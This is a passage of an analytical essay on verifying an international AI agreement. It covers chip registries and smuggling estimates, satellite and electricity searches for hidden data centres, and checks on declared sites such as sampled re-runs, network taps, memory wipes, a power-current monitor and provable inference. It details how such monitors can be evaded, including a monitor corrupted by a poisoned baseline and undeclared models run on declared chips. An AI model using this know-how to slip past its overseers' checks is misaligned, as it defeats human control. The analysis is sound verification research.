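
Nuclear inspectors rely on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that weights mostly lack.

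| Property | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Nobody can copy them, and every kilogram takes new raw material and processing | A few minutes and a cheap drive |
| Conserved quantity | Atoms, apart from predictable decay | None |
| Physical signature | Radiation and distinctive particles | None that differs from other stored data |
| Size | 8 kg of plutonium metal fills about 0.4 litres | A trillion weights fit on one pocket-sized drive |
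| Traces of past production | Isotopes in the product, the waste and the dust | Computer logs, electricity records and the memories of staff |

A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, would fit in a small bag, as would a drive holding a model, so size makes less difference than one might expect. Removing the plutonium reduces the plant's stock, but copying a model leaves the original intact. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and Baker and colleagues put the price of a two-terabyte drive at $90.

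The material balance that inspectors use in nuclear plants has no counterpart for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose a data centre starts the year with one copy of a model, reports no receipts or shipments, and ends the year with one copy. If an employee copies the file onto forty disks during the year, the balance is still 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. More precise measurement would not help, because there is no gap to measure. An operator who removes plutonium from a nuclear plant has to falsify something or explain a shortfall. The data centre employee may have to erase a line in the log of who opened the file, but the state controls that log. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes it as extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

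Weights contain some evidence of their origin. An analyst who has two files can often tell when one is a fine-tuned version of the other. But the analyst needs the hidden file first, and cannot learn from it how many others exist. In North Korea, by contrast, plutonium dust revealed undeclared work before inspectors had found the missing plutonium.

Chip time is the closest thing AI has to a conserved quantity. A chip that is fully occupied with one job for an hour cannot also do another, so the more of a country's chip time inspectors can account for, the less is left for hidden work. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes this argument but warns that the inspectors' figure for total chip time would be wrong if the state were secretly producing chips.

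### How many copies a cluster can run

Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both have a trillion weights, or one terabyte at one byte each. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from an open-source project that makes software for running models, gives sixteen chips as the minimum for Kimi K2 at one byte per weight. The chips in question are H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. On that basis, a cluster of 10,000 chips could run:

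*10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 copies*

The calculation assumes that each copy must fit entirely in the memory of its own chips, with some room left for the text it is processing. It also assumes that every chip works and is used for nothing else.

One copy of a model can handle several requests at once. In a test described in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, a copy running on sixteen H200 chips handled sixteen long requests at the same time and produced up to 340 tokens (word fragments) a second in total. At that rate, 625 copies could handle 10,000 requests at once, producing about 21 tokens a second for each request.

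Newer hardware runs more copies. Developers can also store weights in about half a byte each, often with little loss of quality. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model that uses this method and has 2.8 trillion weights. The chipmaker AMD (2026) found that the model's file is 1.56 terabytes and ran the model on eight of its own chips. NVIDIA lists four- and eight-chip configurations for Kimi K2.6, a successor to Kimi K2.

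| Model | Type of chip | Chips per copy | Copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, one byte per weight | H800 or H200 | 16 | 625 |
| Kimi K2.6, about half a byte | H200 | 8 | 1,250 |
| Kimi K2.6, about half a byte | B200 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Kimi K3, mostly half a byte | MI355X | 8 | 1,250 |

So 625 is a low estimate for a state with the latest chips. The table also shows a weakness of H100-equivalents. They measure speed, but the number of copies that fit on a cluster depends largely on memory. A declaration should therefore list each chip's memory as well as its speed.

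The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can run one copy of Kimi K2. A state could in principle spread 10,000 H100s over 625 unmonitored sites, for about $310 million, without exceeding the limit at any of them. This would be a violation if the treaty counted all the chips under one organisation's control as a single cluster, as Baker and colleagues do, but inspectors would still have to discover who controlled them.

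### Stored and usable models

Inspectors have almost no chance of finding a stored model, but a stored model cannot do anything. To use it, a state needs chips with enough memory, electricity and cooling, software that runs on those chips, and people to operate it. A military model also needs a supply of current information and some way to pass on its orders or advice.

Loading a terabyte onto chips takes minutes, so a state with suitable chips could quickly start using a stored model. Making the model dependable takes longer, because officers would have to learn when to trust it, and engineers would have to connect it to the command network and correct its mistakes. A state that skips this work will be relying on an untested system in a war, but doing it requires running the model repeatedly, on chips that inspectors might find and in front of people who might reveal it.

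It would still make sense to forbid states to keep unconstrained models for military use, even though inspectors could not verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it has no verification protocol. *Verification for International AI Governance* explains that great powers accepted this partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. Under a ban, if a disk containing such a model were discovered, it would be a clear breach that the state could not defend as a harmless backup. Inspectors would report only on whether the state has hidden the means to run a model on a scale that matters.

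### When one copy is enough

One objection is that a single copy of a model in the right place may matter, and two servers are nearly as easy to hide as a disk. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale computing and concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even if its owner runs it on a small scale.

The objection is strongest for tasks where the model has to produce a good answer only once and other equipment carries it out. A single copy could look for a flaw in an air-defence network and write code to exploit it, which attackers could then use against every radar station running the same software. It could also spend weeks working out how to destroy an enemy's missiles before they can be launched. The missiles and aircraft needed for such an attack already exist, so running a thousand more copies of the model might add little.

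One copy is far less useful for work that is continuous and spread over many places. If each copy handles sixteen requests at a time, following 10,000 video feeds would take 625 copies, or 10,000 chips of the older type. Defending thousands of computer networks at once or running a whole army's logistics would also take a large cluster. A state that planned to fight a war this way would need more hardware than fits in a small room.

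An order to attack takes very little computing, so one copy could also give it. But a leader who wants to start a war can give the order in person, and a simple program can pass it on. An unconstrained model changes the military balance only if it can do something that the state's officers and permitted AI cannot. It might in a cyberattack or a disarming strike. Accounting for chips offers B little protection against either, because both need too little hardware to stand out in any national total.

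A declaration built around data centres would leave out small models inside weapons. A drone that picks its own targets without a radio link runs its model on an onboard chip, and that model may have a thousandth as many weights as Mistral Large 4. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. An agreement that covered such models would have to list the weapons themselves.

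## Searching for hidden chips and data centres

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements have inspectors look for chips, because nobody has a practical way to look for weights. Large numbers of chips need a building, power and cooling, whereas weights can be stored on a disk.

Inspectors could keep records of chips from the factory onward, so that they notice when one goes missing. They could also search the country for buildings that house chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight published proposals by the task each would perform. They expect chip records to keep working even if a violation requires only a few chips, but think the search for buildings will fail as the buildings get smaller. They also found that the proposals give less attention to that search than to checks inside known data centres.

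### Following chips from the factory

Chip accounting is feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights while a model runs. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

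Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors at these few plants could follow every new chip through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is unrealistic for now because it would have to be too large and complex.

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then draw up a balance for the whole country:

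*chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − chips that inspectors have seen*

This works for chips because, unlike weights, they can't be copied. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, some of which gets stuck in pipes. Inspectors can count chips one by one, so with perfect records the balance should be exactly zero.

Journalists have drawn up a rough balance of this kind for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks the AI industry, cites reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but no court has established this, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

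Inspectors could also compare the records of buyers and sellers, as nuclear inspectors do for shipments between plants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a likely sign of smuggling. The gap is good evidence that some of the records are wrong, but inspectors can't use it to locate a data centre.

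A registry also has to stay accurate after the chips are delivered. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways of checking where a chip is. It favours a system in which computers at known locations send each chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Inspectors would follow up suspicious results in person. CSET expects such a system to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible price, but warns that its significant shortcomings have had too little attention.

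CSET is concerned with enforcing export controls against smugglers. That is a serious shortcoming here, because a state that wants to hide a data centre can keep it off the internet. Inspectors would then know which chips had stopped replying and could ask about them, but only if those chips had already been in the registry.

Inspectors would also need access to factories on both sides. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported in April that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. The United States could not use records in Taiwan to learn how many chips China's own factories make, and China would have the same difficulty with new American factories. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the measures are technically feasible, but leave aside how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

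### Chips sold before an agreement

The opening stock is the least reliable figure in the balance. There was no registry when companies bought the chips now in use, so inspectors would have to reconstruct years of sales, much as they reconstructed South Africa's production of enriched uranium.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million to known companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

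The "chips" in these figures appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would differ, since a recent chip can count as two or more H100s.

The 15.7 million figure comes from estimates, not from tracing individual chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides them among the big customers using the manufacturers' revenue, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. Its *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips, but it does not cover which country or building they are in.

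Such estimates are too imprecise to reveal a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPU chips is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. If inspectors counted 3.2 million H100-equivalents in Google's data centres, that would fit the public estimate, but several hundred thousand could still be missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and leaves out smaller chipmakers. The estimate of a million unaccounted for is therefore a judgement about how well future investigators would do. With legal access to manufacturers' sales records, they should do much better than outsiders working from financial reports.

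The total is also out of date, because it describes the end of 2025. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's earlier figure for China, just over 5%, counted chips by owner and left out smuggled ones.

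Smuggled chips should worry inspectors more than any other part of the opening stock, because official records place them somewhere else. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the upper end exceeds the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for worldwide.

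The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total is about 375,000 if they cover 80% of the trade and about 3 million if they cover 10%. Epoch AI also discounts the cases for false or exaggerated allegations, and it checks the result against a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and sales per dealer.

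Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and the Chinese government could declare them under an agreement. It might be reluctant, though, because a full declaration would show the United States how many chips had evaded its export controls. An agreement could remove that obstacle with an amnesty for chips that a state declares in the first few months.

Uncertainty about old chips would fade if inspectors controlled the supply of new ones. A hidden cluster could not replace its broken chips, and AI hardware generally lasts several years. Meanwhile, the declared stock would keep growing. A million H100-equivalents were 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025 and would be 2% of a total of 50 million. This smaller share would reduce the danger of a hidden project overtaking the declared ones, but not the danger from what a million chips can do by themselves, because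 working chips can run as many copies of a given model as before.

### Finding the buildings

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits to catalogue 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The site with the most compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. None of these sites is secret, and their owners often advertise them. An earlier version of the catalogue, which Koopmanschap and Barten used, covered facilities with about 15% of the world's frontier chips.

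How far a search of this kind could go depends mainly on the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of facility:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Usual cooling equipment | Where the same equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
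| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of the three sites stands out because it has more cooling equipment than is usual for a building its size. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a building the size of a supermarket is unusual enough to justify a closer look. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look ordinary from above.

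The main test of satellite detection is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The misses suggest a real drop in performance, since a classifier with an even chance of spotting each small site would miss all four only about 6% of the time. But we can't tell from four sites where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the drop begins, or whether a better program would lower that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more.

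A nationwide search would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, inspectors in a country with five million commercial buildings would have 5,000 places to rule out. They would need a second kind of evidence to shorten the list.

Electricity records could help inspectors find a hidden data centre. Most businesses use less power at night, whereas a busy data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. A utility would easily notice a 10-megawatt load but would struggle to tell what it was for. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, and aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency-mining sites. A hidden facility drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of unremarkable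 customers.

Satellite images and power records work well together because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. If images had a 70% chance of exposing a site and power records a 50% chance, and the two failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 85%. A rival can take satellite images without permission, but power records are harder to get because they belong to utilities in the inspected country. The records may also miss a site that generates its own electricity.

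Other methods are less useful for a search. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail, but only if the state lets them fly over. Monitoring network traffic is unlikely to reveal a training run, because most of the traffic passes between chips inside the building. Sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site.

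All these estimates describe facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state works hard at concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Larger sites also need more builders and technicians, any of whom might reveal the site. For state B, a search that found nothing would therefore be fairly strong evidence against a hidden site with several hundred thousand chips, weak evidence against one with 10,000, and no evidence against a container with 100.

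### The limits in proposed agreements

Several proposals set limits far below the size a search could detect. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* limit how many operations a second a cluster may perform. Koopmanschap and Barten list both sets of figures. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so dividing a limit by 10^15 gives the approximate number of H100s it allows. The last row of the table shows the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

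| Rule | Limit in H100s | Chance of finding a site of this size from outside |
|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | Good, even against some concealment |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | Good if nobody hides it |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 1,000 | Poor |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 100 | Close to none |
| Draft treaty, monitored sites only | 16 | Close to none |

The 16-chip limit is 625 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can find with any reliability. It would still be useful, because honest owners would move their chips into monitored data centres, leaving fewer for inspectors to worry about, and a state caught with fifty chips in a warehouse could not claim that the rules allowed them. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would supplement satellite searches for such sites with supply records, compulsory reporting, power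 data, inspections on demand and information from whistleblowers.

Limits on training runs raise the same difficulty. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 operations, and 100 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a run of that size in about 290 days. A state could therefore break the rule inside a shipping container in under a year. The other two proposals ban runs above 10^27 operations, which would take 10,000 H100s nearly eight years at the same rate, or 100,000 of them about 290 days. Searching for buildings could help enforce a ban at 10^27 but would do little to enforce one at 10^24.

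A higher compute limit is easier to check but allows more dangerous training. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models near the frontier in 2025, took four or five times as much compute as the draft treaty's limit. *An International Agreement* defends the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. If that is right, the parties have to accept a limit they can only partly verify.

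### Better algorithms and scattered sites

A limit that is safe when the parties sign the agreement may become unsafe as researchers find training methods that need less compute for a given capability. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips for a year's training would need about 10,000 after two years and about 1,000 after four. Satellites could probably find a site with 100,000 chips, but a site with 1,000 would be hard to tell apart from a hotel.

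Koopmanschap and Barten think this is the main reason detection is likely to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors who track individual chips can keep doing so whatever the limit is, but more people will be able to break the rules. The draft treaty tries to slow the fall by restricting some research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs. The research restriction has its own completeness problem, because ideas are even easier to hide than disks.

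Spreading a training run over many sites would also help a state avoid detection. Chips constantly exchange weight updates during training, so developers normally keep them in one building with very fast connections. Methods that need fewer or smaller exchanges let a developer use slower links between distant sites. In principle, 10,000 chips could then be split among a hundred containers that each draw 100 kilowatts.

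More sites also mean more chances of a mistake. If inspectors had a 2% chance of discovering each of a hundred containers, and the chances were independent, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. The chances would not be independent, since a disguise that works at one site may work at the others. But each site also needs a power connection and people to maintain it, and data passing between sites would have to travel over outside lines that somebody might monitor. Scattering the chips therefore helps a cheat less than the figures for a single container suggest.

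Training is harder to spread across many sites than running a finished model. Copies of a finished model do not have to exchange data, so a state could put each copy on its own two servers in a different town.

### What a covert project could achieve

State B needs to know how much a rival could do with the chips that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to answer this for one kind of danger. It presents, as a recommendation, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide, or one in 400.

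They expect such a project to progress slowly because compute is one of the main drivers of AI research. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for research and development, so the declared projects have about 200 times as much compute for this work as the hidden one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to develop AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

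The branch's figure of 500,000 hidden chips is much less certain than a single number suggests. Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5% of existing chips, or 3 million, six times as many. The scenario's authors gave a range of 0.1% to 1.4%, or 200,000 to 2.8 million of the world's 200 million chips, for a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal and left the United States without unambiguous evidence. They say they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. They are very confident that by 2040 in the scenario, new technology such as reliable lie detectors would have ruled out a covert project. They are less sure, but still think it very likely, that somebody would detect a project with 500,000 chips even without such technology.

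In *AI 2040*, how fast a covert project could advance also depends on how far ideas spread. The declared projects publish their research, so a covert team could read about better algorithms, but it would still have to obtain chips. *AI 2040* therefore recommends that the declared projects advance mainly by adding compute rather than by finding better algorithms. It also warns that covert projects would be far more worrying if the agreement came late, when AI systems were already doing much of the research.

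State A, however, already has its model, and running it takes far less compute than developing a better one. A model the size of Kimi K2 needs sixteen H100s per copy, so 500,000 H100s could run about 31,000 copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years of chip production could run at least tens of millions of agents, and perhaps hundreds of millions, on the best current models. A quarter of one per cent of that capacity may be too little to win a research race, but it could still run tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, which is plenty for a large cyber campaign.

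Measuring a hidden stock of recent chips in H100-equivalents probably understates how many agents it could run. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year that its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because newer chips are better at this work than their rated speed suggests.

How much this should trouble B depends on what the agreement allows. In *AI 2040* the declared systems keep improving, so a model hidden in 2029 would face much better defenders a few years later. If an agreement froze AI at its current level, the hidden model would never become obsolete and might be the only unrestrained model of its quality.

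A search for buildings cannot settle even the limited claim that nobody is secretly running a thousand copies. On H100s, a thousand copies would need 16,000 chips and about 16 megawatts. Satellites should be able to find a site that size if it holds all the chips and nobody has disguised it. With Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, a thousand copies would need only 4,000 chips in 500 servers. At around 14 kilowatts per server, they would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, which is close to the size at which detection starts to fail, and the state could divide the servers among several buildings. B would be more likely to learn about those 4,000 chips from a gap in the accounts, provided the accounts had included them from the start.

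## Undeclared models on declared computers

State A may not need a secret building. Suppose one of its twelve declared sites holds 10,000 H100s. An operator there could load the undeclared model from the disk onto sixteen of them in a few minutes. Satellite images and electricity bills would look the same as usual, and inspectors counting the chips would find none missing.

To rule out undeclared models on declared computers, inspectors have to check what the chips are computing, which is called workload verification. This is easier than searching a country for hidden computers, because the inspectors know where to go. But they would have to distinguish one model's work from another's inside a rival's most sensitive computers.

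### Two checks at a known site

Baker and colleagues separate two questions about a known data centre: whether the operator described the declared computations accurately, and whether it left any out. These are the questions of correctness and completeness again, applied to a site's log instead of a country's inventory.

Suppose the log for one month lists ten million jobs, all under the declared model's name. If A ran 50,000 of them on the unconstrained model, the log is incorrect. If A instead left those 50,000 jobs out of the log, the log is incomplete. The chips did the same work in both cases, but inspectors need different methods to detect each one.

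Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways of answering the two questions: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. They think a full version of any one of these could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that a determined state could get around all three until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

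The security features are the most developed. A chip can produce a signed record of the software it has loaded, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already do this. But B has little reason to trust a signature from a chip made in its rival, A, and A has the same problem with chips designed in B. Baker and colleagues add that states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

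### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can check a log without new chips by repeating some of the work:

1. For each job, the operator saves the input, the output, the hash of the model and any random numbers the software used to choose words. The operator gives inspectors a hash of this record straight away, so nobody can alter it later without being noticed.
2. Inspectors pick jobs at random from the log.
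3. The operator sends the full records of those jobs to a small cluster of computers that both sides have examined and guard together.
4. The cluster loads the declared model, repeats each job and compares the results.

If a share *s* of the logged jobs actually used an undeclared model, and inspectors re-run *n* jobs, then:

*chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^n*

| Share of logged jobs that are false | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
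|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a share *s* of log entries is false, inspectors need about 3 ÷ *s* checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks barely depends on the size of the log. If 0.1% of entries are false, 3,000 checks give the same chance of detection whether the site ran ten million jobs or ten billion. This makes re-running jobs practical. A cluster with 1% of the site's capacity could repeat about one job in a hundred.

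Sampling limits how often a state can cheat, but it is unlikely to catch rare cheating. If A used the unconstrained model for one logged job out of ten million, checking 1,000 jobs would have a one in ten thousand chance of finding it. A single undetected job would not matter if the model's task were watching video feeds, but it would if the task were finding one flaw in B's air defences.

The formula also assumes that every job is in the log. If A never logs the jobs it runs on the unconstrained model, *s* is zero, and so is the chance of catching one, however many checks inspectors make. Like the nuclear inspectors who audited Iraq's declared fuel, they are sampling from a list that the inspected party wrote.

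Repeating a job exactly is hard. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs for AI, explains that the results of ordinary inference depend on the chip's software, how the operator groups requests together and the order in which the chip adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but if one changes a single word, every later word can change too. Developers can write software that avoids this. The version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, ran about 20% slower, while DeepSeek reports very little loss of speed. Without such software, inspectors have to accept small mismatches, which leaves some room for cheating.

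The checking cluster also has to load the declared model and read the requests. For A and B, these would be a military model and the questions officers ask it. Neither side would want its rival near a machine that holds this material, even one they guard together. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

### Records that the operator cannot edit

To find unlogged jobs, inspectors need a record that the operator does not write. One source is a network tap, a device that records what passes through a cable. The chips in a data centre sit in racks, and their output has to leave the rack by cable before anyone can use it. If both sides have vetted the taps, inspectors can draw their sample from the taps' records and ask the operator to account for each message.

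The answers from an unlogged job are then in the pool being sampled. If A sent 50,000 answers from the unconstrained model along with ten million legitimate ones, about 0.5% of the recorded answers would have no honest explanation, and 1,000 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. The operator would have to produce the input and model behind that answer, and the declared model would not reproduce it.

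For this to work, the taps have to cover every route out of the rack, and inspectors have to be able to tell what the recorded traffic means. Baker and colleagues consider the second task an open problem because nobody has yet shown how to use the data passing between chips to establish that a cluster ran only the declared work. They think engineers could fit taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. A small amount of information could also pass inside permitted messages, and statistical checks can limit that amount but not eliminate it.

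Inspectors could also cap the rate at which data leaves a rack. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one terabyte takes about 28 hours, so a cap at that level would greatly slow the exchange of weight updates, and with it ordinary training. It would not stop an unconstrained model from answering questions. The copy of Kimi K2 that produced 340 tokens a second would send out roughly 1.4 kilobytes of text a second, so the cap would allow the output of more than 7,000 such copies.

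Wiping a rack's memory is more relevant to state A's disk. Inspectors fill the memory with random data and ask for it back. If the rack returns all of it correctly, there was no room left for another file, and the operator can then load the approved model while the inspectors watch. In an early test, Amodo Design, a company that builds verification equipment, needed about a day to wipe one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough space for a hundred models the size of Mistral Large 4.

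Another approach is to account for the chips' time. Sensors estimate how much work the site did in total, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs to find out how much work those needed. A large difference suggests that some work was not declared. As with the accounts of a plutonium plant, the same percentage error leaves a larger amount unaccounted for at a larger site. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, 500 chips on a 10,000-chip site could be doing undeclared work without being detected, which is enough to run 31 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. Across a million declared chips, the same margin would cover 3,125 copies, all running at declared sites.

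The margin is hard to reduce because chips rarely run at full speed. They sit idle until data or customer requests arrive. An operator can also overstate how long a job needs to take. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need good models of how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster, and list this as an unsolved problem.

### Listening to the power supply

A chip's electricity use varies with its work, so a sensor on the power cable might reveal what kind of work the chip is doing as well as how much. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped around the cable measured the current almost 200,000 times a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover periods when the chip was idle, reading prompts, generating text, training a model or doing work unrelated to AI.

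Most earlier attempts gave a program examples of both training and permitted work and let it learn the difference. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way, and Rahman and Tajdari 98%. But detection in the latter study fell to 43% for one type of disguised training the program had not seen. Kimpson instead gave a program recordings of permitted work only and had it flag anything that looked different. Inspectors using this method do not have to guess how a state might disguise its training.

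The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran the program as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five stretches. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

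One false alarm in 8.8 hours is good for one chip, but the same rate would be unmanageable at a large site. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is also uncertain, because the chip was busy for only 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours. From those 29 minutes, Kimpson can conclude only that the rate while generating text is probably below 6.3 an hour.

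The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor signaled an alarm almost the whole time the chip did that work. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because inspectors would notice it and make a new recording.

When the recording included some training, the monitor learned to treat training as normal and later missed it. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working well. In one test, the monitor completely missed the most difficult case when training made up only about 5% of the part of the recording used to set the alarm threshold.

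Inspectors can test a monitor by running some training themselves to see whether the monitor reacts. Kimpson recommends this but found that a corrupted monitor could pass such a test and still miss training that looked more like permitted work. It is safer for inspectors to be present when the operator makes the recording and to make sure that nothing else is running. Kimpson compares the problem to checking a nuclear warhead against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template came from a real warhead. In the terms used for Iraq, a corrupted recording can reduce *d* to zero while every null result still looks normal.

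For state B, the method must be able to tell one model's inference from another's, and Kimpson's experiment does not establish that it can. All the AI work used a single model design with 168 million weights, about one six-thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4, and no test compared two models answering the same requests. The method raises an alarm when the current does not resemble the recordings, so a hidden model of a different size or design might set one off.

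The model on state A's disk has the same size and design as the declared one. The chips would perform the same sequence of multiplications and additions on slightly different numbers, and would probably draw almost the same current. The numbers somewhat affect a chip's power use, but nobody has shown that a sensor could use this effect to tell a restrained model from an unrestrained copy. Until somebody does, B should assume that a power sensor has almost no chance of detecting the switch.

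### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can deal with the switch directly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a developer commit to one model and then prove that a particular response came from it. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the developer cannot later claim that it belongs to a different model.
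2. A computer runs the model on a request and records the intermediate results.
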